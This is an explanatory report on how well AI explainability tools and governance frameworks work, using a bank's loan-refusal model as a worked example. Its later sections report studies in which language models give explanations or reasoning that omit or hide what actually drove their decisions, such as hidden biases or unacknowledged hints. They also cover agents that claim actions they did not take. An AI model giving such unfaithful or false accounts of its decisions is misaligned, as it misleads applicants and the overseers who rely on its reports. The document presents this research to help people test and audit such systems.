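Retraining a model can change the reasons for its decisions even when its accuracy stays the same. IBM's *Configuring explainability* describes monitoring software that takes a baseline global explanation and a stability threshold from the user and calculates how stable the global explanation remains. This can catch large shifts, but averaging across applicants can also hide them. Suppose late payments lower the scores of half the refused applicants by 20 points, and low income lowers the scores of the other half by 20 points. If retraining swaps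 the two groups, each feature still lowers scores by an average of 10 points, although every applicant's main reason for refusal has changed. The bank should therefore also regenerate the letters for its fixed set of refusals and count those whose reasons have changed.

The reasons can also change without retraining. The bank's requirement compares each applicant with last year's average, which changes every January. In the example letter, a €1,000 fall in the average debt would change the second reason. The bank should rerun the tests when it updates the baseline, and warn loan officers that identical applications may receive different letters before and after the update.

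### When documents and tests conflict

Suppose the bank's policy document states that the model does not use gender, but the SHAP chart attributes part of the model's output to gender. AI Verify recommends raising serious control gaps with management or a governance committee, but doesn't specify which evidence the committee should trust.

The developer should first check whether the document and the chart describe the same version of the model. If they do, the developer can find out which one is wrong by switching the recorded gender in 1,000 applications and running the model again. If any score changes, the document is wrong and the bank should stop the release. If no score changes and gender is not among the inputs, the explainer is probably wrong, as can happen with conditional SHAP values.

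A direct test should generally outweigh a document on questions about what the model computes. But only records can show what people did, such as whether the bank consulted applicants or an independent reviewer approved the model. If these records are missing, good test results can't replace them, and nobody should create records of consultations or reviews that didn't happen.

The seriousness of a conflict also depends on its direction. A missing memo for an interpretable model, as in the sample report, is a paperwork problem that the team can fix after checking why it chose the model. A "yes" next to a failed fidelity test is much worse, because applicants may act on false reasons. The bank should hold back the letters until the test passes, and keep both the original answer and the correction on record. If the developer replaces "yes" with "no", the final report will look consistent, but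 the validator won't learn that someone approved letters without checking them.

### Why the Dutch government reused the tests

An organisation can also use AI Verify's software without adopting its checklist. The Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK) decided to add the software's technical tests to its own Algorithm Management Toolkit (AMT), and explains why in a technical decision record, *AMT-0005 Add support to run technical tests via AI Verify*.

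With AI Verify's software, the ministry would get SHAP, accumulated local effects and fairness tests without having to write them. The software also loads models and data and checks that it supports them. Developers can add their own tests, and the ministry would benefit from tests that others add later. The software returns results in a standard data format, which the ministry could save in a database or include in a system card, a document describing an AI system. The ministry planned to run the tests in a self-contained software package and follow their progress from its own tool.

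The record lists the drawbacks. The developer of each test decides what the output contains, so the ministry can't count on getting every figure it wants. A SHAP test, for example, could produce a chart without the background data needed to interpret it. The ministry also depends on the model and data formats that AI Verify supports. To test a model written in R, a programming language popular with statisticians, someone would have to change AI Verify's core software.

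These are good engineering reasons, and shared code also lets many users find its bugs. But they don't show that the explanations are faithful, so the ministry would still have to test that for each model. It would also need its own questions about who receives an explanation and who approves it. The ministry has specified that its technical tests may extend beyond AI Verify's.

### Software that reads the answers

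A large organisation may have hundreds of completed questionnaires and too few experts to read them. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the travel technology company Amadeus, describes software that turns the answers into a list of compliance gaps and suggested remedies.

The software first searches each answer and its accompanying note for phrases that reveal a gap. For instance, it distinguishes a team that has no accuracy measure from one that measures accuracy before release but never afterwards, because the two need different remedies. It also looks for notes that undercut a positive answer, such as a "yes" with "partially" or "roadmap" in the note. A language model classifies the answers that these phrase rules can't settle. It then reads all the answers together and removes a gap if another answer clearly shows that the company has dealt with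 it. In a second stage, the software ranks possible remedies from a catalogue.

The researchers tested the software on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. The published rates imply that the software found 32 of them and raised eight false alarms, while GPT-4o, given a few examples, found 24 and raised 29. The software's F1 score, which reflects both missed gaps and false alarms, was 0.831, compared with 0.533 for GPT-4o. About 87% of the software's top five remedies were relevant, but they covered only 28% of the actions that experts had listed.

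The result is promising, but the test was small. The researchers developed the categories partly by checking them against real questionnaires from six families of AI, and the test systems also came from six families. If some of the same answers were used in both development and testing, the score would be too favourable. The researchers also did not formally measure how often the two experts agreed.

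For explainability, the bigger limitation is that none of the test items involved interpretability, although the software has rules for it. The 37 gaps concern accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight, four areas of the EU's AI Act. The software's F1 score was 0.68 in the closest category, which covers missing information that would help human overseers understand a system's abilities, limits and outputs. The results therefore give a bank no reason to expect the software to detect that nobody had tested its refusal letters for fidelity.

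Comparing answers with each other can also make the software miss real gaps. In preliminary tests, it reduced false positives from 69% to 12%, but at aggressive settings the share of real gaps found fell from 100% to 71%. In a case like the sample report, the "yes" for recording how the company arrived at its final model might cancel the "no" for documenting its considerations, even if neither document existed. The software never runs the model, so it can't detect a confident but false answer.

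It does best where a rule requires a simple comparison. It correctly identified every case in which a company kept its logs for less than the Act's minimum of six months. A bank that kept its logs for seven months would pass, but if an applicant contested a refusal after eight months, the bank would already have deleted the inputs.

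## How the tools are chosen, read and recommended in practice

The Dutch ministry examined AI Verify's software and recorded the advantages and disadvantages of adopting it. A small lender is more likely to choose an explainer because it appears in a government guide or official catalogue. The safety of that choice depends on how carefully somebody checked the tool beforehand and whether the lender's developers can interpret its results.

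### What the World Privacy Forum counted

In their 2023 review for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon looked at more than 30 governance tools and related programmes, 18 of which fully met their definition of a tool. They read research from 2017 to 2023 on measuring fairness and explainability, and focused on three methods that scholars had criticised: SHAP, LIME, and fairness software based on the US "four-fifths rule". They checked which of the 18 tools mentioned, recommended or incorporated any of these methods.

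The four-fifths rule comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A bank that approved 50% of men and 38% of women would fall below this threshold, because 38 is 76% of 50. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law uses the rule as a first check in an investigation. Kaye and Dixon object to software that applies it automatically, often to decisions unrelated to US hiring.

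Seven of the 18 tools met the criterion. Two of the methods in the table, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and the University of Chicago's Aequitas, are fairness packages that use the 80% threshold.

| Tool | Criticised method | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's standard terms for buying AI | LIME | A possible explanation tool |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | SHAP | A method for neural networks, with a detailed workbook section |
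| India's responsible AI approach document | SHAP, LIME | Mentioned in connection with explainability |
| Singapore's Veritas, for financial firms | SHAP, LIME, AI Fairness 360, Aequitas | Options, with a warning about explanation methods |
| Singapore's AI Verify | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | SHAP runs as part of the software |
| US Government Accountability Office's AI framework | AI Fairness 360 | An example of guidance to consider when setting goals |
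| OECD's catalogue of tools | All three | 15 entries |

Kaye and Dixon write that six tools from national governments refer to SHAP or LIME. But according to their appendix, only four of the six come from national governments, including two from Singapore. The other two come from the Inter-American Development Bank and the OECD, which are international organisations.

Nine of the OECD's 15 entries involve Shapley values, and another three involve LIME. At least two of the nine, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, estimate how much each training example is worth to a model, so most criticisms of the shares SHAP assigns to features do not apply to them directly.

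### Whether a mention is a fault

The count does not distinguish between very different references. The US framework is on the list because it names AI Fairness 360, a package with several algorithms, one of which draws on a 2015 paper that used the 80% threshold. An agency could follow the framework without running that algorithm. One of the Veritas documents suggests LIME or SHAP but warns that explanation techniques "may themselves introduce bias", which is the sort of caution Kaye and Dixon want.

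If the count covers only SHAP and LIME, it falls to six of 18, or a third. Only AI Verify and the development bank's handbook go much beyond naming or listing a method. The percentage describes these 18 tools and not governance tools in general, because the sample is small and the researchers chose tools partly to cover every region. One tool more or less would change the percentage by more than five points.

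The claim became stronger as other people repeated it. Andrews reported in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws". VentureBeat wrote that they included "faulty fixes". Kaye used a similar phrase in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), but explained that the 38% covers tools that merely mention SHAP or LIME. She also stressed that the review had found a lot of good work.

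Some of the review's technical language is loose. Its appendix classes all three methods as "off-label", a term for prescribing a drug for a use regulators have not approved. The term fits a hiring rule applied to loans, but not LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues designed to explain the predictions of any classifier. A bank that uses LIME on its credit model is using it as intended, even if the result is poor.

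Kaye and Dixon also state, citing an interview, that LIME will give a different explanation when it is rerun on the same case. Patel later measured less variation than this suggests. The top three features typically stayed the same, and fixing the random seed removes the variation altogether. The review attributes the errors of both LIME and SHAP to replacing a complex model with a linear one. That describes LIME well, but SHAP values can be exact and still mislead.

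The worry still has some basis. AI Verify sets no fidelity requirement, so a developer could reasonably take the government's choice of SHAP as sufficient assurance. A better review would record what each guide recommends SHAP for, because the count doesn't distinguish sensible uses from bad ones. It is sensible to use SHAP to look for bugs in a credit model, but not to tell applicants what to change based on its results.

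### Documentation, quality cycles and disclosure

Kaye and Dixon's most practical remedy is to document each tool. The documentation would give the developer's name, the release date, the results of any validation, the cost of running the tool, how to complain about it, and the contexts in which people should and should not use it. For SHAP, the statement of context could be: "Use this to investigate a model, and record the baseline. Do not use it alone to advise people on how to change a decision." A guide that included this statement could recommend SHAP with far less risk.

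They also propose borrowing the plan-do-check-act cycle from ISO 9001, a widely used standard for quality management. The developer of a governance tool would first define its purpose, a performance measure and a cut-off for acceptable quality. The developer would then run experiments, including adversarial tests, in which someone tries to make the tool fail. After that, the developer would review the tests, ideally with outside experts, publish the results, improve the tool and repeat the cycle.

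The cut-off is hard to set for explainers, because few fidelity metrics come with a threshold for a good score. ISO 9001 concerns how an organisation manages quality, so a supplier could follow the cycle conscientiously and still choose a cut-off that its product was sure to pass. Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that little is known about how well such standards work for AI governance tools.

Their third remedy is to disclose who financed, developed and published a tool, and who can change its source code. Kaye told Hendrix that technology companies should help design these tools but should not be "grading their own homework". Chile's procurement terms are a useful example because they make the public agency, not the vendor, responsible for choosing suitable fairness metrics. A bank buying a credit model could do the same for explanations by writing its own fidelity test into the contract. Buyers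 may still put price first. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools* page, Chile's social security and medical insurance agency has since struggled to weigh criteria such as discriminatory impact against vendor cost.

The reviewers also have ties to the tools. Andrews notes that Dixon helped to create the OECD catalogue, and the coordinator of the development bank's programme reviewed the report before publication. These connections are public, and both tools are still on the list of seven.

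In Andrews's article, Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, agreed with the report's concerns but said that the OECD could not vet every tool and did not endorse any of them. The OECD was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool. Dixon told VentureBeat at the time that a concentrated effort could bring meaningful improvements within six months.

### How the OECD catalogue vets its entries

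Nearly three years later, software was adding explanation tools to the OECD's catalogue. The entry *explainX/explainx*, for a Python toolkit that explains opaque models, is labelled "Auto-discovered on 2026-09-03 by OECD Catalogue Automation".

OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a program that searches GitHub, where many developers publish their code, and selects AI projects by their stars, which work like bookmarks, and forks, which are copies made by other developers. ChatGPT then fills in fields such as the tool's purpose and target users, and a later review checks the quality of the data. One passage puts the popularity threshold at the 90th percentile and another at the 99th, a difference between admitting about 100 of 1,000 candidate projects and admitting about ten.

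Choosing tools by popularity is a poor way to avoid the problem that Kaye and Dixon raised, since the explainers they criticised are very popular. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a survey of 390 AI auditing tools by Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, found that SHAP was the most popular on GitHub among the tools for analysing model performance. GitHub stars may show that many developers found a project interesting, but not that any of them tested whether its explanations were true.

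The OECD's statements about vetting conflict. According to the catalogue's description, OECD staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, and the submission form promises vetting before publication. Yet a disclaimer on the catalogue's pages warns that the tools "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD". The most likely explanation is that staff check a tool's description but not the tool itself. Even so, the OECD warns elsewhere that the catalogue may contain errors and omissions.

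The explainX entry also has an "AI Validation Analysis", which gives the toolkit 4 out of 5. The reasoning on explainability is based on the tool's "stated goal" of producing explanations, and the reasoning on fairness is based on the project's own descriptions of what the software can do. The analysis doesn't mention anyone running the toolkit on a model, so the score seems to measure how well the project's description matches the OECD's objectives. A developer could easily mistake it for a test result.

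Users can correct some of this by submitting accounts of their experience, but the explainX entry had none. It showed 454 stars and 60 forks, with no advice on when not to use the toolkit. The OECD also removes initiatives that nobody updates for two years, so abandoned projects should eventually disappear, but it doesn't explain who is responsible for updating an entry that its own software created.

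A bank can still use the catalogue to find candidate tools. Before adopting explainX, the bank's developer could test it on the old credit formula, for which the correct contributions are known. The test would take perhaps an afternoon and be more useful than the score of 4.

### What data scientists make of the results

People can misread even a well-tested explainer if they don't know what its numbers mean. By 2020, many developers faced this risk. Kaye and Dixon cite a study by Umang Bhatt and colleagues, who asked people at 30 organisations which explanation methods they used. Feature importance was the most common method, and Shapley values were its most common form.

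In the same year, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used interpretability tools. According to Kaye and Dixon's summary, many users of SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what SHAP values represented. Some trusted the tools partly because they were popular, even without understanding the output. This finding is serious because a loan officer or manager would ask these data scientists for help with a chart. However, the study is six years old, and today's data scientists have had much longer to learn about SHAP's limits.

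Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 specialists in auditing at 24 organisations and found them more sceptical. One, at a technology start-up, was "still not convinced of the validity" of some methods in common use. Another, at a government agency, pointed out that altering a model's inputs can produce combinations that no real user would have. The researchers recruited interviewees through their professional networks and referrals, so they probably knew more about the methods than a typical developer does.

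Recent research gives little evidence of whether readers have improved, because few papers test explanations with people. Participants in Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues' 2026 study rated how clear explanations were, but people can misread a chart they find clear.

The bank could test its staff by showing them the chart for the refused applicant from the old formula, which gives −15 for late payments, and asking how many points the applicant would gain with no late payments. The answer is 20, because the applicant has two late payments and the formula deducts 10 points for each. The chart shows −15 because it compares the applicant's two late payments with an average of 0.5. Anyone who answers 15 has mistaken the late payments' share of the score for a forecast of the gain, and might pass the error on to an applicant.

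With the neural network, nobody can work out the answer from the chart, so the right response is to change the input and run the model again. A developer who confidently gives a number anyway has misunderstood SHAP, and more training on reading charts might not fix that. The bank should therefore also make it easy to rerun the model, for instance by putting a "what if" box beside the chart.

People can also understand an explanation and then ignore it. Kaye and Dixon cite research by Tim Miller suggesting that doctors, for example, may disregard a recommendation and its explanation because they feel the system is taking over their decision. A comprehension test would not detect this, so the bank would have to compare loan officers' decisions with and without the chart.

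### Where tools are missing

Ojewale and colleagues also sorted their 390 tools by the stage of an audit each supports. The largest group, with 184 tools, helps auditors set or manage standards. It includes 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists and other self-assessments, but only six methods for developing standards with the people affected. Only 8% of the tools in this group contain code or data, so a bank that starts from one of them will usually have to build the test itself.

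Another 116 tools analyse performance, and 33 of these deal with explainability. About 42% of the explainability tools are proprietary, compared with 22% of all the tools in the survey. Access to the code matters more for explainers than for most software, because a bank that can't inspect it may be unable to find out how the explainer fills in missing features.

Auditors also have 43 tools for discovering harms and 42 for collecting data, but far fewer for some other steps. Only 12 give them controlled access to models or data, and only two help them communicate their results, both by visualising datasets. The number of tools is only a rough guide to need, because a bank needs only one good way to report its results. But the interviews point to real difficulties. A government auditor described having to find and combine open-source tools to cover criteria such as explainability and privacy,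 which takes expertise that many organisations lack. Someone at a start-up saw a communication gap between lawyers and engineers.

An interviewee at a large technology company suggested that regulators divide their guidance into "must", "should" and "could". "Must" would be a legal minimum in non-technical terms, "should" a precise and feasible way to meet it, and "could" best practices for the most ambitious. For loan refusals, the "must" might be to give the applicant the main reasons, the "should" to replace one input at a time in 100 cases, and the "could" to test whether applicants can spot an error in their file. This would give a small lender somewhere to start without limiting what a large one does.

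The survey focuses on audits of deployed systems. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also covers development. The researchers narrowed 1,313 papers to 226 tools and recorded which roles and stages each tool addresses and whether its creators had presented any evidence that it was usable or effective. Only 82 tools (36.3%) had such evidence. The paper reports that 151 did not, but the total and the percentages both imply 144.

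The table shows how many of the 82 tools address each of five roles. A tool can address several.

| Role | At the bank | Share of the 82 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Data scientists and engineers | 78.0% |
| Designers | Product managers and compliance experts | 53.7% |
| Leaders | Executives | 18.3% |
| End users | Loan officers | 11.0% |
| Affected communities | Applicants | 9.8% |

The tools are also spread unevenly across the stages of development. About 60% of the 82 tools address statistical modelling, but only 17% address the first stage, when an organisation decides whether an AI system is worth building. None of the tools for that first stage serves end users, and only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, serves affected communities. Many of the tools for affected people concern monitoring, when the system may already have harmed them. Before the bank chooses a model, its loan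 officers and applicants would therefore find little to help them say what they need explained.

Even 36.3% is generous, because the researchers accepted a hypothetical case study as validation. They report how well two of them agreed on stages and roles, but not on validation. They also left out tools that consist of a single explanation method, so the percentage doesn't measure how often researchers have tested explainers such as SHAP.

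The two reviews judge some of the same tools differently. Kuehnert and colleagues found only two validated tools that cover every stage of development, and one of them, the US accountability framework, is on Kaye and Dixon's list of seven. Kuehnert and colleagues also give AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas as examples of validated tools, while Kaye and Dixon criticise both. Both reviews can be right, since a framework can be usable at every stage and still point developers to a doubtful method. A developer who sees a tool described as "validated" should ask what was tested, and on whom. If the evidence is a case study with an invented company, the bank still has to try the tool on its own model and with its own loan officers.

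## Language models that explain themselves in words

Explainers such as SHAP assume a table with fixed columns and a model that returns a number. Suppose the bank now gives its loan officers a language-model assistant that reads the applicant's file and covering letter, recommends approval or refusal, and writes a paragraph of reasons. A letter has hundreds of words, no obvious "average letter" can serve as a baseline, and removing words often turns a letter into nonsense. The reply is free text, so the developer has to decide what to measure in it before attributing that measurement to parts of the input. Many developers also rent the model through an interface that only accepts and returns text, so they can't use methods that need its internals.

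Developers can get around some of these obstacles. In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani (2025) adapted LIME to prompts, giving each word a share of the change in the model's replies. The method works through an interface, and Dehghani applied it to GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. The resulting heatmap shows which words in the prompt mattered, but not whether the paragraph of reasons that the loan officer reads is true.

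A language model asked why it refused an applicant will write a fluent explanation, whatever the actual cause was. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Either text can leave out whatever decided the case. An assessor therefore learns almost nothing from the existence of an explanation, and has to put most of the effort into testing whether it matches what caused the decision.

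### AI Verify's items for generative AI

AI Verify's feature-contribution test doesn't apply to generative AI, so the remaining item for these systems is documenting the choice of model. AI Verify gives open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, as an example of models that can better explain their output. It suggests explanation techniques including "counterfactual prompts" and word clouds.

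Open weights are an odd example because they let a developer look inside a model but are not themselves an explanation. Counterfactual prompts, in which the developer changes one detail and sees whether the reply changes, are more useful. But AI Verify doesn't specify how many prompts to try or require anyone to compare the changes in the replies with the reasons the model gave. A word cloud, which prints frequent words in large type, might show little more than that refusals often contain the word "income".

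Like ALTAI, the framework accepts that companies can't always explain an output and may then need other measures, such as accountability and transparent communication. It also notes that "mechanistic interpretability", working out which internal computations produce a model's output, "is still nascent". A company with a language model could easily miss this note because it appears under reproducibility, beside an item that applies only to traditional AI. The item on telling people which factors led to a decision does cover generative AI. A bank could meet this item by passing on to the applicant the reasons the assistant gave, even if nobody had tested them.

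### Changing one fact at a time

Developers can use counterfactual prompts to test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful to its decisions. If changing one fact reverses the recommendation, the reasons should mention that fact. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this test and applies it to hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might matter. The software then writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor, and the model under test makes a decision on both. The researchers call a factor an "unverbalized bias" if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

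Five of the seven models approved loans for women slightly more often than for otherwise identical men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without giving gender as a reason. Three favoured applicants with better English, by up to 4.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one reply and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

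These effects are small. For about a third of the biases the researchers found across all three tasks, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, so a developer should treat any single figure as a lead to follow up. All seven models also date from 2025. In a check with known answers, the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias secretly, and the software caught 34 of 40 cases. It raised no false alarms in 40 cases where the model stated its bias openly.

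The researchers count a factor as cited even if the reasoning dismisses it as irrelevant, a definition that suits a bank badly. Grok 4.1 Fast often described an applicant's background in terms such as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background had in fact changed the decision, that would be a false denial, which is worse for a loan officer than not mentioning the background at all. Yet under this definition, the factor could be left off the list of hidden biases.

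### Testing the loan assistant

The bank could run a smaller version of this test through the interface alone. Say it worries that the assistant marks down people who write poor English. The developer takes 1,000 past applications and prepares two covering letters for each, one in fluent English and one in halting English, with the same facts. The assistant makes a recommendation on both:

| | Halting letter: approve | Halting letter: refuse |
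|---|---|---|
| **Fluent letter: approve** | 610 | 42 |
| **Fluent letter: refuse** | 18 | 330 |

The model approves 652 applicants with fluent letters and 628 with halting ones, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Its recommendation changes for 60 applicants, of whom 42 are approved only with the fluent letter and 18 only with the halting one. Some of these changes may be noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs, but noise should favor each version about equally often. If the quality of the English made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.27% of the time.

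How conclusive that result is depends on how many factors the developer tried. With 20 factors and the usual 5% threshold, an average of one would look significant by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the threshold by the number of factors. Here that would lower it to 0.25%, and the result would narrowly miss it. The developer should then repeat the test on a new, larger set of applications.

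Next, the developer reads the reasons in the 60 changed pairs. Suppose five mention the applicant's English and the rest cite debt or income, which were the same in both versions. Before judging whether five is too few, the developer should submit the fluent letters twice and count how many recommendations change anyway. If 30 do, about half of the 60 changes are probably noise, and even perfectly faithful reasons would mention English in only about 30 pairs, which is still far more than five. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version only once, so noise may have lowered some of their citation rates too.

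The test also needs a factor that the assistant is supposed to use. The developer could change "no late payments" to "two late payments" and require the reasons to mention the late payments in, say, 90% of the pairs where the recommendation changes, after allowing for noise. A pass mark like this makes no sense for English, because an assistant that openly wrote "refused because of poor English" would be faithful, but the bank should still withdraw it.

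### Planting a hint

A developer can also plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If it switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. In a 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

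*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Depending on the model, the hint was acknowledged in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did, so a bigger model's explanations aren't necessarily more faithful.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence of a hint and systematically suppress it. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is usually short and omits most of the reasoning. Either way, the gap matters to the bank, because an applicant would see only the answer. The measured rate also depends on the counting method, since three automatic classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases produced rates that spanned 12.9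 percentage points.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a variant that inserts the hint into the model's reasoning. In one example, the inserted thought is that the model should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The researchers then check whether the model discloses this reason for leaving him out. A developer can run this variant only if the interface allows edits to the reasoning.

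Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests stop working as models improve, because hints no longer change better models' answers and there is nothing left to measure. That will probably happen eventually, but judging by Young's totals, hints still changed about 29% of the answers. The bank could easily test whether hints affect its assistant by adding a line to 200 files saying that the branch manager expects an approval. If no recommendation changes, the bank learns that this kind of pressure doesn't work, but nothing about the assistant's explanations.

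### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues propose testing what a reader can do with an explanation. The reader sees the model's answer to one case and predicts its answer to a similar one, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

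If a loan officer predicts 70 of 100 recommendations correctly without the assistant's reasons and 79 with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the reasons mislead the officer.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five readers predicted the next answer wrongly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that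 it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Much of the gain may come from having any sensible explanation. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The gain dropped in all five families, which is decent evidence that a model's explanation contains some information about that model that another model's explanation lacks. But the drop is small, so a high score doesn't show that the explanation came from the process that produced the answer.

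Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with both people and language models, using explanations from older models such as GPT-4. Both groups predicted the models' behavior better with explanations. Among the language models making predictions, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker one and about 15 for the stronger one, which gained less partly because it already predicted well without explanations. Step-by-step reasoning helped no more than a justification written after the answer. Since the benefit depends so much on who reads the explanations, the bank should run the test with its own loan officers.

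### Looking inside the model

None of these tests shows how the model got from the letter to the recommendation. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that tracing the exact causal path requires more than inputs and outputs. Researchers have developed several techniques for this, including sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", chosen from thousands or millions, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. An attribution graph traces which features influenced which others in producing a particular output. Dehghani shows a graph next to a word heatmap for the same prompt. The heatmap ranks the words, while the graph also shows intermediate steps.

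The graph appeals to assessors because a developer can intervene on what it shows. If a feature for poor English is active in many refusals, the developer can suppress it and see whether the recommendations change. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work that examined a model's internals and confirmed that its representations of demographic groups caused biases like the ones they found.

This requires the model's weights and a way to read and alter its activity while it runs. A bank can do that with an open-weight model on its own computers, which partly justifies AI Verify's preference for such models. A bank that rents a closed model depends on the provider for this.

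The results so far don't justify relying on these methods for an assessment. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs describe a simplified replacement for the model, so they can misdescribe the original. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods both at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output. MIB, another benchmark from that year, found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than a model's ordinary neurons for locating the variables it uses in a task. Both benchmarks used small open models, so the results may not hold for larger or newer ones. For now, the bank could use a graph to form a hypothesis, then test it by changing the letter.

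### Singapore's assurance pilot

In 2025, the organisation behind AI Verify matched 17 companies and public bodies that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists inaccuracy as a priority risk for 15 of their applications, and inadequate transparency towards users for only one. None of the report's example metrics tests whether an explanation is true.

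"Faithfulness" is a misleading name for one metric used to test generative AI. It measures how well an output agrees with the documents supplied to the model, which can mean either that the documents support the output or only that they don't contradict it. An assistant could score 100% under either definition while leaving out the real reason for every recommendation. A bank that sees "faithfulness: 0.95" in a supplier's report should ask what the number measures.

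The pilot's most useful advice for explainability is to test the steps inside an application as well as its final output. Changi General Hospital uses a language model to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up. Its tester, Softserve, compared the facts the model extracted with an expert's version, and used the decision tree in the medical guideline to work out which recommendation those facts implied. These checks help locate a mistake, though testers of four applications complained that they couldn't trace the steps in enough detail.

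The bank could go further and use the language model only to extract income, debt and late payments from the file, then let the old formula make the decision. A loan officer could check those three facts against the documents, and the reasons for the decision would be exact. The bank would lose whatever the assistant gains from the rest of the letter, but it could measure that loss before deciding whether to make the change.

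The organisers didn't ask for test results, so the pilot shows how firms test their applications but not how well the applications performed. The draft testing guide that followed didn't cover explanations. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, it covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attacks at that stage.

### Whether an agent's log explains its actions

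An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a task over several steps, for example by searching databases or sending messages. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. In both versions, IMDA advises companies to log the agent's plan and reasoning so that the user can "evaluate and verify" them. In the revision, it also warns people who oversee agents that chain-of-thought reasoning "may not be a faithful explanation of the agent's actions". The corresponding passage in the January version recommended training people to spot "inconsistent agent reasoning" but did not include this warning.

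The warning applies only to the plan and the reasoning in a typical log, because the model wrote them. The software around the model can record what happened, including database queries, replies and human approvals. Suppose the bank's assistant becomes an agent and tells a loan officer that it checked the applicant's payment history. If a complete log contains no such query, the claim is false. If the log contains the query and a reply listing two late payments, the claim is true, but the officer still doesn't know whether the payments affected the recommendation.

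Logged reasoning can still help developers find faults. In a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its reasoning suggested that it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed it had to include everything. Even if this reasoning was misleading, the developers would lose little by giving the agent a more specific instruction and checking whether its behaviour changed.

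An auditor who relies on the same text takes a bigger risk. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, lets an agent handle routine IT requests such as password resets, while a reviewer audits a sample of its reasoning every two weeks. An audit every two weeks is proportionate there because the company can reverse these actions. But a refused applicant may lose a house before the next audit. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning will also probably accept a false reason if it sounds convincing.

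Explanations of what an action will do are easier to check. Before Tencent's coding agent runs a complex command, it describes the effect in plain language, for instance that a backup will leave the original database unchanged. A programmer can compare that description with the command. The bank's agent could state which fields it is about to change in an applicant's file, and ordinary software could confirm that it changed nothing else.

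The developer can replay the case from the log to find out why the agent recommended a refusal. If the log includes the database's reply, the developer can edit that reply to show no late payments instead of two, rerun the agent from that point several times, and compare the recommendations with those from reruns of the original. This works only while the same version of the model is available. A bank that rents its model should therefore get the provider to agree to keep each version in service for longer than applicants have to contest a decision.
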